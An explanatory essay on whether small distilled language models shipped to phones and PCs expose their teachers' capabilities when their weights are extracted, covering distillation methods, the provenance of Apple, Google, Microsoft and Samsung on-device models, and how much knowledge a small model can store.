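# Whether small distilled models shipped to devices expose their teachers' capabilities

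## What distillation is and what "exposing the teacher" can mean

Phones and personal computers now run on-device language models, which are small enough to work without a data centre. Developers often get a better small model by training it on the outputs of a far larger one. This is called distillation, and the larger model is the teacher and the smaller one the student. When a student is shipped to a device, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, are stored on hardware that belongs to somebody else, who may be able to copy them. Whether the copy exposes the teacher depends on what the student learned from it and on what "exposes" means, since people use the word for several different things.

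### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model generates text by drawing a token according to those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the process.

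Ordinary training uses text that already exists. At each position the model gives some probability q to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights to lower −log q. This loss is zero when the model is certain of the right token, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero. The target is a single token, so it doesn't show which of the other tokens would have been plausible and which absurd.

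### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Distillation in its modern form comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who worked on image and speech recognition. They noticed that a classifier's wrong answers hold information. A good one gives a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a much larger one than its probability of being a carrot. So they trained the student on all of the teacher's probabilities, now usually called soft labels. With logits z and a "temperature" T, the teacher's probability for option i is

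p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, so very small probabilities that would otherwise barely affect the loss have more influence on it.

Hinton and his co-authors trained a large network on handwritten digits that made 67 test errors and a smaller one that made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the soft labels on the other digits, which record how much a given 8 or 2 looks like a 3. The experiment is small by present standards, but it suggests that leaving a subject out of the student's examples may not prevent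 the student from learning it.

In a language model, the soft label is the teacher's probability for each possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "At breakfast she drank a cup of" and only three next tokens are possible. The teacher gives "coffee" 0.60, "tea" 0.39 and "ink" 0.01, and happens to write "coffee". A student trained only on the written sentence gets "coffee" as its target, without the soft label's information that "tea" was also likely and "ink" very unlikely.

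There are two standard measures of the gap between teacher and student. Write P for the teacher's probabilities and Q for the student's:

forward KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

reverse KL = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)]

Forward and reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are both zero when the teacher and student agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights the differences between the models by the teacher's probabilities, and reverse KL weights them by the student's. Training on soft labels minimises forward KL because the soft-label loss equals forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which does not depend on the student (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*).

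Here are two imperfect students of the breakfast teacher, with natural logarithms throughout.

| | coffee | tea | ink | loss on the written token "coffee" | forward KL | reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | – | – | – |
| Narrow student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| Wide student | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The narrow student scores almost perfectly on the one written token. It does much worse than the wide student on forward KL, because it gives tea a probability of only 0.01 where the teacher gives 0.39, and that term alone is 0.39 × log(0.39/0.01) = 1.43. It does better than the wide student on reverse KL, because the wide student puts 30% on ink, to which the teacher gives a very low probability. The narrow student's low probability for tea adds almost nothing to its reverse KL, because that term is weighted by the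 student's own 0.01. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) gives this as the reason training with reverse KL passed on so few new facts in its experiments.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters mainly because a phone-sized student usually cannot match its teacher exactly. Forward KL pushes the student to cover every continuation to which the teacher gives substantial probability, which can lead it to give probability to nonsense as well. Reverse KL makes the student concentrate on a few likely continuations, so its output is less varied. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that the better choice varied with the task.

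### Training on the teacher's text, and on the student's own

A second form of distillation needs only the teacher's text, not the probabilities that soft labels require. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a paper on machine translation, describes training a teacher, having it translate the training sentences, and training the student on those translations as if people had written them. The Chinese company DeepSeek did much the same on a larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), fine-tuning existing models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 samples.

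This may be the only route for outsiders. Swift and Psounis (2026) point out in *KDFP* that anyone distilling a proprietary model has only its inputs and outputs, whereas a company distilling its own teacher has no such limit. In principle, sampled text can provide the same information as soft labels, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. Enough samples would reveal the 39% for tea, but estimating the 1% for ink accurately takes hundreds of samples of the same sentence, while a soft label supplies it at once.

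Both forms train the student on text it didn't write. In use, however, the student continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead to contexts its training never covered. Song and Zheng cite a result from the theory of imitation learning that, in the worst case, small errors at each step add up to a total error that grows with the square of the number of steps. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write while the teacher scores each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the older methods to watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice will seldom reach. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach grade the novice's own moves.

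The choice of whose text the student trains on is separate from the choice of which KL divergence it minimises. Agarwal and colleagues vary both. Their basic on-policy method uses forward KL, while Thinking Machines uses reverse KL. Both methods need the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, which its developer can get easily but a customer often cannot.

### When the owner copies the student

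Extraction, which means copying an on-device model's weights off the device in usable form, is often possible. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on protecting such models, warns that weights stored on phones can leak to the phone's user, and cites earlier work in which most mobile apps left their models entirely unprotected. That finding covers only apps, and companies that build models into the operating system may protect them better.

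The owner then has the whole student, and can run it unobserved, retrain it and pass it on. In practice the student is now much like an open-weight model, whose weights are published for download, except that its developer did not choose to publish them. Refusal training offers limited protection at this point. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging published weights by the most that a capable actor could draw out of them with further training, rather than by how the model behaves as released. The recommendation was written for models near the frontier, meaning the most capable of the day, but the reasoning also holds for a small model that has left its developer's control.

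The owner does not have the teacher's weights or its training data, and cannot see how the teacher would respond to a new prompt. Any exposure of the teacher has to come through the student. Four different claims go under that name:

1. The student holds much of the teacher's general capability, so a copy of it amounts to a cheap copy of a good part of the teacher.
2. The student holds hazardous knowledge or skill, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, that could help someone cause mass harm.
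3. The student reveals facts about the teacher, such as which model it was, how it tends to answer or how its developer trained it.
4. The student makes it easier to distil more from the teacher through its API, the interface through which customers send it requests.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A capable general assistant may have no useful knowledge of virology if its developer kept the subject out of training. A student built only to find flaws in software could be hazardous but poor at nearly everything else. A weak student might still reproduce an unusual phrase that reveals which model it was distilled from. Hazardous knowledge endangers the public, while the other claims mostly concern the developer's commercial position, at least at first.

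### Marginal exposure

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded broad agreement on that standard, and Tse and colleagues still use it in late 2026. For a copied student, the counterpart is marginal exposure, meaning what the student gives an attacker beyond what free open-weight models and public sources such as search engines and textbooks already provide.

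An attacker need not work on a phone, so the right comparison for the student is the best open-weight model that the attacker's hardware can run, which may be many times the student's size. A student could therefore have a large share of its teacher's skill and still have a marginal exposure near zero. Facts about the teacher need a different baseline, because an unrelated open-weight model contains none of them. That baseline is what the developer has published and what any paying customer can learn by asking the teacher questions.

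This measure needs care for two reasons. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse and found that most past studies had not made the comparison clearly, so the lack of demonstrated marginal risk is weak evidence that none exists. Tse and colleagues add that small increases can compound from one release to the next. If every extracted student that circulates becomes part of the baseline for the next, many increases that each look harmless may add up to a large one.

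### Two phone models with the same scores

Suppose two developers ship models of the same size and design on phones. One developer distilled its model from a frontier teacher, and the other trained its model only on ordinary text. Both models get the same score on every test, and someone extracts both.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation cannot beat ordinary training at predicting text when both get enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient only up to a compute threshold, which rises with the student's size. A developer with enough data or compute could therefore match a distilled student's text prediction without using a teacher.

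Copying the distilled model gives a thief no more general capability than copying the other model, because what the thief can do depends on the weights, and the two models perform equally well. Distillation may have saved the distilled model's developer a great deal of money, but the thief gets a finished model either way.

The answer for hazardous knowledge is the same only if "every test" includes tests on hazardous subjects after an attacker has retrained both models. Real test suites are finite, and distillation gives some reason to test beyond them. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) had small teacher networks memorise random labels, then trained students on the teachers' soft labels for only part of the data. In one illustration, the students got about half of the withheld labels right, where guessing would give a third. The distilled phone model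 might therefore hold something that its teacher memorised but that was not stated in its own training examples. The ordinary model, however, may have been trained on hazardous web pages that the distilling developer removed. Knowing where a model came from helps in deciding what to test it for, but it cannot replace the test results.

The two models clearly differ in what they can reveal about a teacher, because the second doesn't have one. They can differ in this way even if their test scores are equal. Both might answer "coffee" while one gives "tea" a probability of 0.39 and the other 0.10, and a test that marks only the answer will miss the difference. They can also get the same number of questions wrong but fail on different ones. The distilled model's characteristic mistakes, and the probabilities it gives to answers it doesn't choose, may reflect its particular teacher. However, Busbridge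 and colleagues found that the gap between teacher and student, measured by KL divergence, widens as the teacher gets better, so a phone-sized student of a frontier model is likely to be an imprecise copy.

The distilled model is plausibly more useful for further distillation than the ordinary model, though the thought experiment cannot settle by how much. It already answers more like the teacher, so it might need fewer queries to get closer. It also provides soft labels of a sort, but they are the student's own, and they are least reliable where the student failed to follow the teacher. Someone who wants to learn what the teacher does in those cases has to query the API, as the owner of the ordinary model would.

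Capability matters again if the scores can differ. Distillation is attractive because, on a limited training budget, it often produces a better small model than ordinary training would. If a phone maker used it to ship a student that was better than any open-weight model an attacker could run, or better on one hazardous subject, a copy of that student would have real marginal exposure, though no more than a copy of an equally good model trained without a teacher.

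## Which on-device models are students, and of which teachers

Unlike in the thought experiment, it is often unclear which real phone models had a teacher. Companies describe the design of their on-device models in some detail but say much less about whose outputs they trained them on. A phrase like "based on" or "in collaboration with" can mean shared weights, a shared architecture, or training on another company's text, and these have different consequences when someone copies the model.

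### Apple's 2025 model

The best documented student is the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple put on its devices in 2025. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) explains how the company built the teacher from the student. Apple first trained the small model without distillation on about 14 trillion tokens. It then enlarged the model into a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers hold many blocks of weights ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. In this technique, called sparse upcycling, every expert starts as a copy of the small model's block, and further training makes the copies diverge. Apple put 64 experts in every second layer and trained the enlarged model on another 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data. Finally, it repeated the last tenth of the small model's training, about 1.4 trillion tokens, this time with a distillation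 loss from the enlarged model.

The design allows a rough guess at the teacher's size. In models of this type, the blocks that Apple copied usually hold about two thirds of the weights, or about 2 billion of the 3 billion here. Apple made 64 copies of the blocks in half of the layers, so about 1 billion weights became 64 billion. The rest of the model adds about 2 billion, for a total of over 60 billion parameters, of which the model uses only a small part for any one token. This is well short of the size of a frontier model. The teacher also wasn't Apple's own server model, which the company trained separately on 13.4 trillion tokens.

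So this student's soft labels came from an enlarged version of itself that had seen somewhat more data. The rest of the training is less well documented. Apple used synthetic text at several stages, and used a "teacher model" it doesn't identify to generate questions and answers about images.

### Apple's 2026 models and Gemini

In January 2026 Apple signed a multi-year agreement with Google to base its own models on Gemini, as *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* recounts. The first results came in June, when Apple announced five models, two of which run on devices: AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, with 20 billion, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time. The larger model fits on a phone or laptop because most of it stays in flash storage, but it needs Apple's most capable chips. Apple staff confirmed on the company's developer forum that the on-device model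 now differs between hardware tiers, so the model an owner could copy depends on their device.

Apple's announcement describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". It lists synthetic data among the training material but doesn't name a teacher. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said at a press talk after the launch that Apple had trained four of the five models, including both on-device ones, on proprietary data with reinforcement learning. He said these four were also "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

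MacRumors summed this up as a "distillation-based" contribution, "not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* later printed the summary as a quotation from Subramanya, but the words are the outlet's. Its reading is reasonable all the same, but Subramanya's remark leaves a good deal open, because "outputs" could be any of several things:

- Gemini could have written answers that Apple's models learned to imitate.
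- Google could have supplied Gemini's soft labels.
- Gemini could have graded answers that Apple's models wrote during reinforcement learning. Grades would shape how the models behave but would pass on few facts.

Subramanya also didn't say which Gemini models Apple used, or how much of the training used them. At the same talk, Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers. Federighi may have meant only that no Gemini model runs inside Apple's product, or that the teacher was a version of Gemini that Google doesn't sell. Either meaning is consistent with Subramanya's remark.

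Apple writes that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialised, but doesn't say where that foundation came from. If it began as Google's weights, the on-device models would be built on Gemini's weights as well as being its students.

In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) studied Core Advanced on a MacBook without opening any model file, partly by observing how its tokenizer divides text into tokens. The tokenizer has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, one of Google's open-weight models. Apple's 2025 model had a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, so Apple has evidently replaced its own vocabulary with Google's. According to Google's report on Gemma 3, Gemma 3 uses the same tokenizer as Gemini 2.0.

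A shared vocabulary helps distillation with soft labels, because the teacher's and student's probabilities then refer to the same tokens. A model built from Google's weights would normally share the vocabulary too. But Apple could also have chosen a good tokenizer that anyone can download, and trained only on Gemini's text. The match makes a close technical connection more likely but doesn't show which kind it was. In its announcement, Apple promised a technical report for later that summer. In late October, Simon was still piecing together a model card, the page where a developer normally describes its model, because Apple hadn't published one for Core Advanced.

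### Google's Gemini Nano

Google supplies its Gemini Nano model to Android phones through a system service called AICore, so that all apps share one copy. In its 2023 report on the original Gemini family, Google described two sizes of Nano, with 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, both distilled from larger Gemini models. Google has said more about the design of later versions than about their teachers.

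*The latest Gemini Nano with on-device ML Kit GenAI APIs* (Chang, Huang and Yan, 2025) announced the third version, nano-v3, which arrived with the Pixel 10 in August 2025. In *ML Kit's Prompt API*, Google describes nano-v3 as "built on the same architecture as Gemma 3n", an open-weight model for phones, and refers to a "shared foundation". An architecture is a model's design, and two models with the same design can have entirely different weights, like the two phone models in the thought experiment. "Foundation" suggests a closer relationship, but it doesn't establish that nano-v3 started from the weights that Google published.

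Google has been clearer about the origin of Gemini Nano 4. McCullough (2026), in *Gemma 4*, calls the open-weight Gemma 4 its "base model", and Google publishes Gemma 4 under the permissive Apache licence. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Nano 4 has two versions, Nano 4 Fast, which comes from Gemma 4 E2B, and Nano 4 Full, which comes from Gemma 4 E4B. The E stands for "effective" parameters, the ones that must be held in fast memory. E2B has about 2 billion of these and E4B about 4 billion, and both models store more parameters in total.

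Phones with Gemini Nano 4 are now on sale. In August, *Gemini Intelligence requires Gemini Nano 3, Google lists first Nano 4 phones* (Li, 2026) listed seven: the four Pixel 11 models and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip8, Z Fold8 and Z Fold8 Ultra.

Google's announcements for Android developers don't name a teacher for Gemma 4. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained the Gemma 3 models with distillation, but it didn't identify the teacher then either. Nano 4 is therefore probably an indirect student of some larger Google model, through Gemma 4, though this inference rests on how Google trained earlier Gemma models.

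### Microsoft and Samsung

Microsoft's Edge browser has used Phi-4-mini, a 4-billion-parameter model whose weights Microsoft publishes. Windows PCs with AI chips carry Phi Silica, a model of about 3 billion parameters that Microsoft describes as a derivative of the open-weight Phi-3.5-mini. The agent in the Windows settings menu uses Mu, a 330-million-parameter model that Microsoft says it distilled from its Phi models.

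Microsoft wrote in its 2024 technical report on Phi-4 that earlier Phi models largely distilled the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4, through synthetic text that GPT-4 had produced. Since Mu is a student of Phi models, it is two steps removed from GPT-4, a frontier model of its day.

A newer family, Aion 1.0, is replacing some of these. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) offered web developers a preview of Aion-1.0-Instruct, which is smaller than Phi-4-mini and can run on PCs without a graphics chip. The company planned to publish the model's weights in July. Microsoft also plans to include a second model, Aion 1.0 Plan, in Windows to carry out multi-step tasks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Microsoft Announces Aion 1.0, The On-Device SLM Family Built Into Windows* gives its size as 14 billion parameters, but this secondary report is the only source for that figure. The teachers of both models, if they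 had any, are unknown.

Microsoft has argued against using other companies' models as teachers. It trained MAI-Thinking-1, a much larger model of its own, mainly on text written by people and avoided synthetic data in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* reports the company's view that a student of a third-party teacher inherits the teacher's design choices and generalises less easily, so direct training makes behaviour easier to steer. Microsoft has an interest in making this argument because it has just spent heavily on its own training. The point about inheritance still matters here, because a student that inherits its teacher's design choices can also reveal them.

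Samsung's three foldables run Google's Nano 4, and the Galaxy S26 runs Google's nano-v3, so copying either model would expose Google's work rather than Samsung's. Samsung also has its own model family, Gauss. It announced the second generation in November 2024 in three sizes, and the smallest, Compact, is meant for devices. Samsung didn't give parameter counts or identify a teacher in the announcement, and it hasn't published the weights.

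| Model | Parameters | Teacher | Evidence for the teacher | Open-weight base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on-device model (2025) | about 3B | 64-expert enlargement of the same model | documented by Apple | no |
| AFM 3 Core | 3B | Gemini frontier models, extent unknown | Apple executive, quoted in the press | no |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20B total, 1–4B active | Gemini frontier models, extent unknown | Apple executive, quoted in the press | no |
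| Gemini Nano v3 | not public | unknown | – | same architecture as open Gemma 3n |
| Gemini Nano 4 Fast / Full | about 2B / 4B effective | probably a larger Google model | inferred from earlier Gemma models | yes, Gemma 4 E2B / E4B |
| Phi-4-mini (Edge) | 4B | partly synthetic text, source unclear | partly documented by Microsoft | the model is itself open-weight |
| Phi Silica | about 3B | GPT-4, through the Phi family | documented for the family | yes, Phi-3.5-mini |
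| Mu | 0.33B | Phi models | documented by Microsoft | no |
| Aion 1.0 Instruct | under 4B | unknown | – | release planned for July 2026 |
| Aion 1.0 Plan | 14B | unknown | size from one secondary report | unknown |
| Samsung Gauss 2 Compact | not public | unknown | – | no |

### Why the immediate teacher is often mid-sized

Apple's 2025 model and Mu both had immediate teachers far below the frontier, but Google distilled the first Gemini Nano from larger Gemini models, and the earlier Phi models learned from text generated by GPT-4. Still, there is a good economic reason to expect mid-sized teachers wherever a developer wants soft labels in bulk.

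Suppose a developer wants soft labels for every token of a long training run. The teacher has to process each of those tokens once. By a common rule of thumb, that costs about 2 arithmetic operations per active parameter, while training the student costs about 6 per parameter of its own. With N_T for the teacher's active parameters and N_S for the student's, the ratio of the two costs is

teacher's cost / student's cost = 2 N_T / 6 N_S = N_T / 3 N_S

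Training a 3-billion-parameter student with a teacher of 100 billion active parameters would take about 11 times as much compute for running the teacher as for training the student. With a teacher of 4 billion active parameters, the ratio falls to 0.44. The ratio for Apple's enlarged model should be near the lower figure, because each token uses only a few of the model's experts. Apple reports that its method cut the cost of training the teacher by 90% and made the soft labels much cheaper to produce.

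A developer can afford a frontier teacher in the later stages of training, which need far less text. DeepSeek fine-tuned its smaller models on 800,000 samples. If each ran to 5,000 tokens, the total would be 4 billion, about 1/350 of Apple's 1.4 trillion. A developer could therefore use a cheap teacher or none for most of the training, and a frontier model's outputs near the end. Subramanya's word "refined" fits this pattern, though it doesn't prove that Apple followed it.

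Anything Mu learned from GPT-4 had to pass through a Phi model first, and those models are themselves small, at 14 billion parameters or fewer. Each step loses something, and a thief who copies Mu has no access to the earlier steps. A student that a frontier model has only refined has learned from it directly, but on a limited set of prompts that its developer chose. Neither kind of student is a compressed copy of the frontier model, though the phrase "distilled from Gemini" might suggest one.

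### When the base is already public

Gemini Nano 4 raises a more basic doubt about whether extraction matters. Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026, and the first phones with Nano 4 followed in August. By then anyone could download the base without touching a phone. If W stands for a model's weights, the only thing that a thief gains is the difference,

Δ = W(device) − W(base)

which consists of whatever Google did to the model after the point at which it published the base. If Google also stored the weights in fewer bits for the phone, subtracting one set from the other would give the later training mixed with rounding errors. The same reasoning applies to Phi Silica. In the case of Phi-4-mini the published model is the product, and there is hardly any Δ to steal.

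How much protection this offers depends on the size and content of Δ. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* promises that code written for Gemma 4 will work on Nano 4 phones, and says Nano 4 adds "additional performance optimizations". *Gemini Nano on device* (Muntenescu and Gaymond, 2026), by two members of Google's Android staff, also describes the same architecture optimised for Android hardware. Taken at face value, these descriptions imply that Δ mostly affects speed and battery life, and that a copy would reveal very little.

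But later tuning can matter a great deal. DeepSeek's distilled models also started from published bases, and their skill at long reasoning came from fine-tuning. If DeepSeek had shipped those models on a phone and kept the weights secret, Δ would have been the part worth stealing. If Google refined Nano 4 on Gemini's outputs after the Gemma 4 stage, a copy of Nano 4 could expose some of that work. Google's descriptions neither suggest this nor rule it out.

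The argument also doesn't establish whether the base model is safe. If Gemma 4 contains hazardous knowledge, Google exposed it by releasing the weights, and locking down the phone would not undo that. In that case, the published model is the one to examine, and it is much easier to examine than a protected one.

This argument doesn't apply to Apple's 2026 models. Core Advanced has the most parameters of any model here, Apple has published no base for it, and an Apple executive has said that outputs of frontier models went into it. If extracting any of these models exposes a teacher, Core Advanced is the most likely to do so. But a thief would have to find the copy more useful than models that are already free, and in mathematics it did worse than they did. Simon gave 20 problems to Core Advanced and three open models on the same Mac, and Apple's model came last. The test was small, and Apple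 advises developers against using the model for basic mathematics, so it may do better at the work it was built for.

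## How much knowledge a phone-sized model can store

A model's weights take up a fixed number of bits, so a small student can't store everything a far larger teacher does, however good its training. How much this limits what the student exposes depends on how many bits of knowledge fit into each parameter and which knowledge the student stores. Knowledge here means parametric knowledge, the facts a model can recall from its weights alone, without a document or a search tool.

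### Counting facts in bits

One way to measure the information in a fact is to count the possibilities it rules out. If a person's birthday could be any of 67,200 dates, picking out the right one takes log2(67,200), or about 16 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a test on this idea by inventing millions of people and giving each a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, a total of 47.6 bits per person. Because the attributes are random, a model can't infer them and has to store them.

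They turned these facts into short biographies and trained models in the style of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on nothing else. Then they measured the loss on only the words that state a fact. If a model gives the right answer a probability of one half, it is still missing one bit. With N people, P parameters and losses in bits per person, the amount stored is roughly

bits per parameter = N × [(47.6 − loss on facts) + (log2 N₀ − loss on names)] / P

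The second bracket credits the model for having learned which of the N₀ = 160 million possible names occur in the data.

Models of 1 million to 500 million parameters reached about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Their depth and width hardly affected this. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, most of the models could also use what they had stored to answer questions about the other half.

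Models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven eighths of the training text described people who appeared too rarely to be learned, capacity for the useful facts, at 100 appearances each, was up to 20 times lower. Marking the useful biographies with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, cut the loss to a factor of 2. Real training text is full of rare and useless detail, so 2 bits per parameter is closer to an upper limit than to what a typical model stores.

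### Why other experiments give other figures

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, removed language from the test altogether. Their training sequences were 64 tokens long, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each contained exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A trained model's probabilities determine how far one could compress those sequences with the model's help, and the saving counts as memorised:

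memorised bits = 704 × number of sequences − compressed length given the model

As the researchers enlarged the dataset, the saving rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. For models of up to 20 million parameters, that capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision raised capacity by only 9%, which suggests that most of the extra bits weren't storing anything. The paper's headline figure is 3.6 bits per parameter.

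Two differences probably explain much of the gap between 2 and 3.6. A model trained on random tokens only has to store them, while a model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each name to its facts. The random strings were also repeated far more often during training. One model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 of them, and its training run was long enough to repeat a dataset of that size more than 50,000 times. Neither paper separates the two effects. Morris and colleagues describe the lower estimate as obtained through quantization (storing each weight in fewer bits), but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the loss and used quantization only as a further test.

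A third figure, 0.78 bits per parameter, is lower than either. It comes from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which applies the random-data method to random labels in very small models, the smallest of which stored only about 5,000 bits. Bits per parameter therefore depend on the task and the training. The 2-bit figure is the most useful here because it concerns facts that a model can be asked about. But the models behind it had at most about half a billion parameters, so applying it to a trillion-parameter teacher is a very large extrapolation.

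### The sum at 2 bits per parameter

The custom Gemini model that Google made for Apple has 1.2 trillion parameters, according to press reports. It can serve as an example of a large teacher, though it isn't a confirmed teacher of any on-device model. At 2 bits each, 3 billion parameters hold 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

| Model size | Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | Ratio to the large model |
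|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.75 GB | 1 to 400 |
| 20 billion parameters | 5 GB | 1 to 60 |
| 1.2 trillion parameters | 300 GB | – |

The ratios would be the same at 1 bit per parameter or 3.6, as long as both models store the same amount per parameter. They probably don't, because a very large model is hard to fill. Each invented biography is about 70 tokens long. Filling a 3-billion-parameter model with biographies that each appear 1,000 times would take about 9 trillion tokens, which is less than the 14 trillion that Apple used for its 2025 model. Filling the 1.2-trillion-parameter model would take about 3,500 trillion. Ordinary text is very different from these biographies, so the exact numbers aren't reliable, but they suggest that a large teacher has a lot of unused room and that the real gap in knowledge is smaller than 400 to 1.

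The small model's share also looks less negligible in absolute terms. Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If so, a 3-billion-parameter model filled to capacity could hold over 40% of that, and a 20-billion-parameter model could hold all of it using less than half its capacity.

### When each weight has only 2 bits

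The estimate is too high for Apple's 2025 on-device model. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple compressed the model to 2 bits per weight, except for the table that represents the vocabulary, which uses 4. Each 2-bit weight is −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, times a scaling factor. Three billion such weights occupy 6 billion bits, exactly the amount of factual knowledge that the estimate assigns to them. Storing that much would leave no room for grammar, following instructions or anything else.

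Allen-Zhu and Li offer some guidance on how much lower. They trained models with 16-bit weights, then rounded the weights. Rounding to 8 bits lost almost no stored knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Facts therefore took up 25% of the available storage at 8 bits and 17.5% at 4 bits. If the share in a 2-bit model were in the same range, 3 billion parameters would hold between 0.13 and 0.19 GB of knowledge, and the ratio to the large model would widen to between 1:1,600 and 1:2,300.

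That is probably too pessimistic, because Apple used quantization-aware training instead of rounding a finished model. In this method, the model computes with rounded weights while training continues to adjust the precise versions of those weights, so the model learns to work with the rounding. Apple then added adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to recover some of the lost quality. Allen-Zhu and Li themselves suggest that good 4-bit models may need rounding during training.

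*MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) supports this. It describes a Meta model with 1.08 billion parameters that was trained on soft labels from Llama 4 Scout, which is about 100 times its size. It reports only minor losses on standard benchmarks with quantization-aware training at 4 bits. Benchmarks that mostly test common knowledge and reasoning could still miss a loss of rare facts, and 2 bits is a harsher limit than 4.

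Apple describes the 2025 model as "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". When it announced the 2026 models, Apple said that they also went through quantization-aware training, but did not give the number of bits per weight. If Core Advanced also uses 2 bits, the same rough reasoning would lower the estimate of its capacity for facts from 5 GB to about 1 GB.

### Common facts survive and rare ones don't

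A ratio of total capacities doesn't show which facts the smaller model keeps. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026, not Allen-Zhu's co-author) tested factual recall in 201 models with 1,400 questions, later reduced to 1,311 by removing ambiguous ones. It sorted the questions into seven tiers, from facts that a model with half a billion parameters can recall to facts that none of the models used to set the tiers could recall. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, and the second includes the composer of the *Enigma Variations*. The next three include, in order, the founding years of Hunan Normal University, Lawrence Heritage State Park and the town of Eliot, Maine.

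| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1B | 87% | 60% | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3B | 95% | 88% | 31% | 7% | 2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4B effective | 99% | 88% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20B | 99% | 95% | 64% | 26% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B, about 4B active | 99% | 98% | 62% | 35% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 98% | 98% | 64% | 36% | 15% |
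| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning mode | 1.6T | 100% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | not public | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 95% |

The 3-billion-parameter model comes close to GPT-5.5 on the facts most people would think to ask about. By the fourth tier, it recalls 7%, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. Most of a large model's extra capacity evidently goes into facts that few texts mention.

Over 93 open-weight models, the average score across all seven tiers rises by about 16 points for every tenfold increase in parameters:

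score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log10(parameters in billions)

The formula gives 32% for 3 billion parameters and 73% for 1.2 trillion, so a model with 400 times as many parameters scores a little more than twice as high. A few facts appear in a great many documents, but far more appear in only a handful, and each step towards rarer facts takes many more parameters. The score overstates the share of all facts that a model holds, because every tier has about the same number of questions, while the world has far more obscure facts than famous ones.

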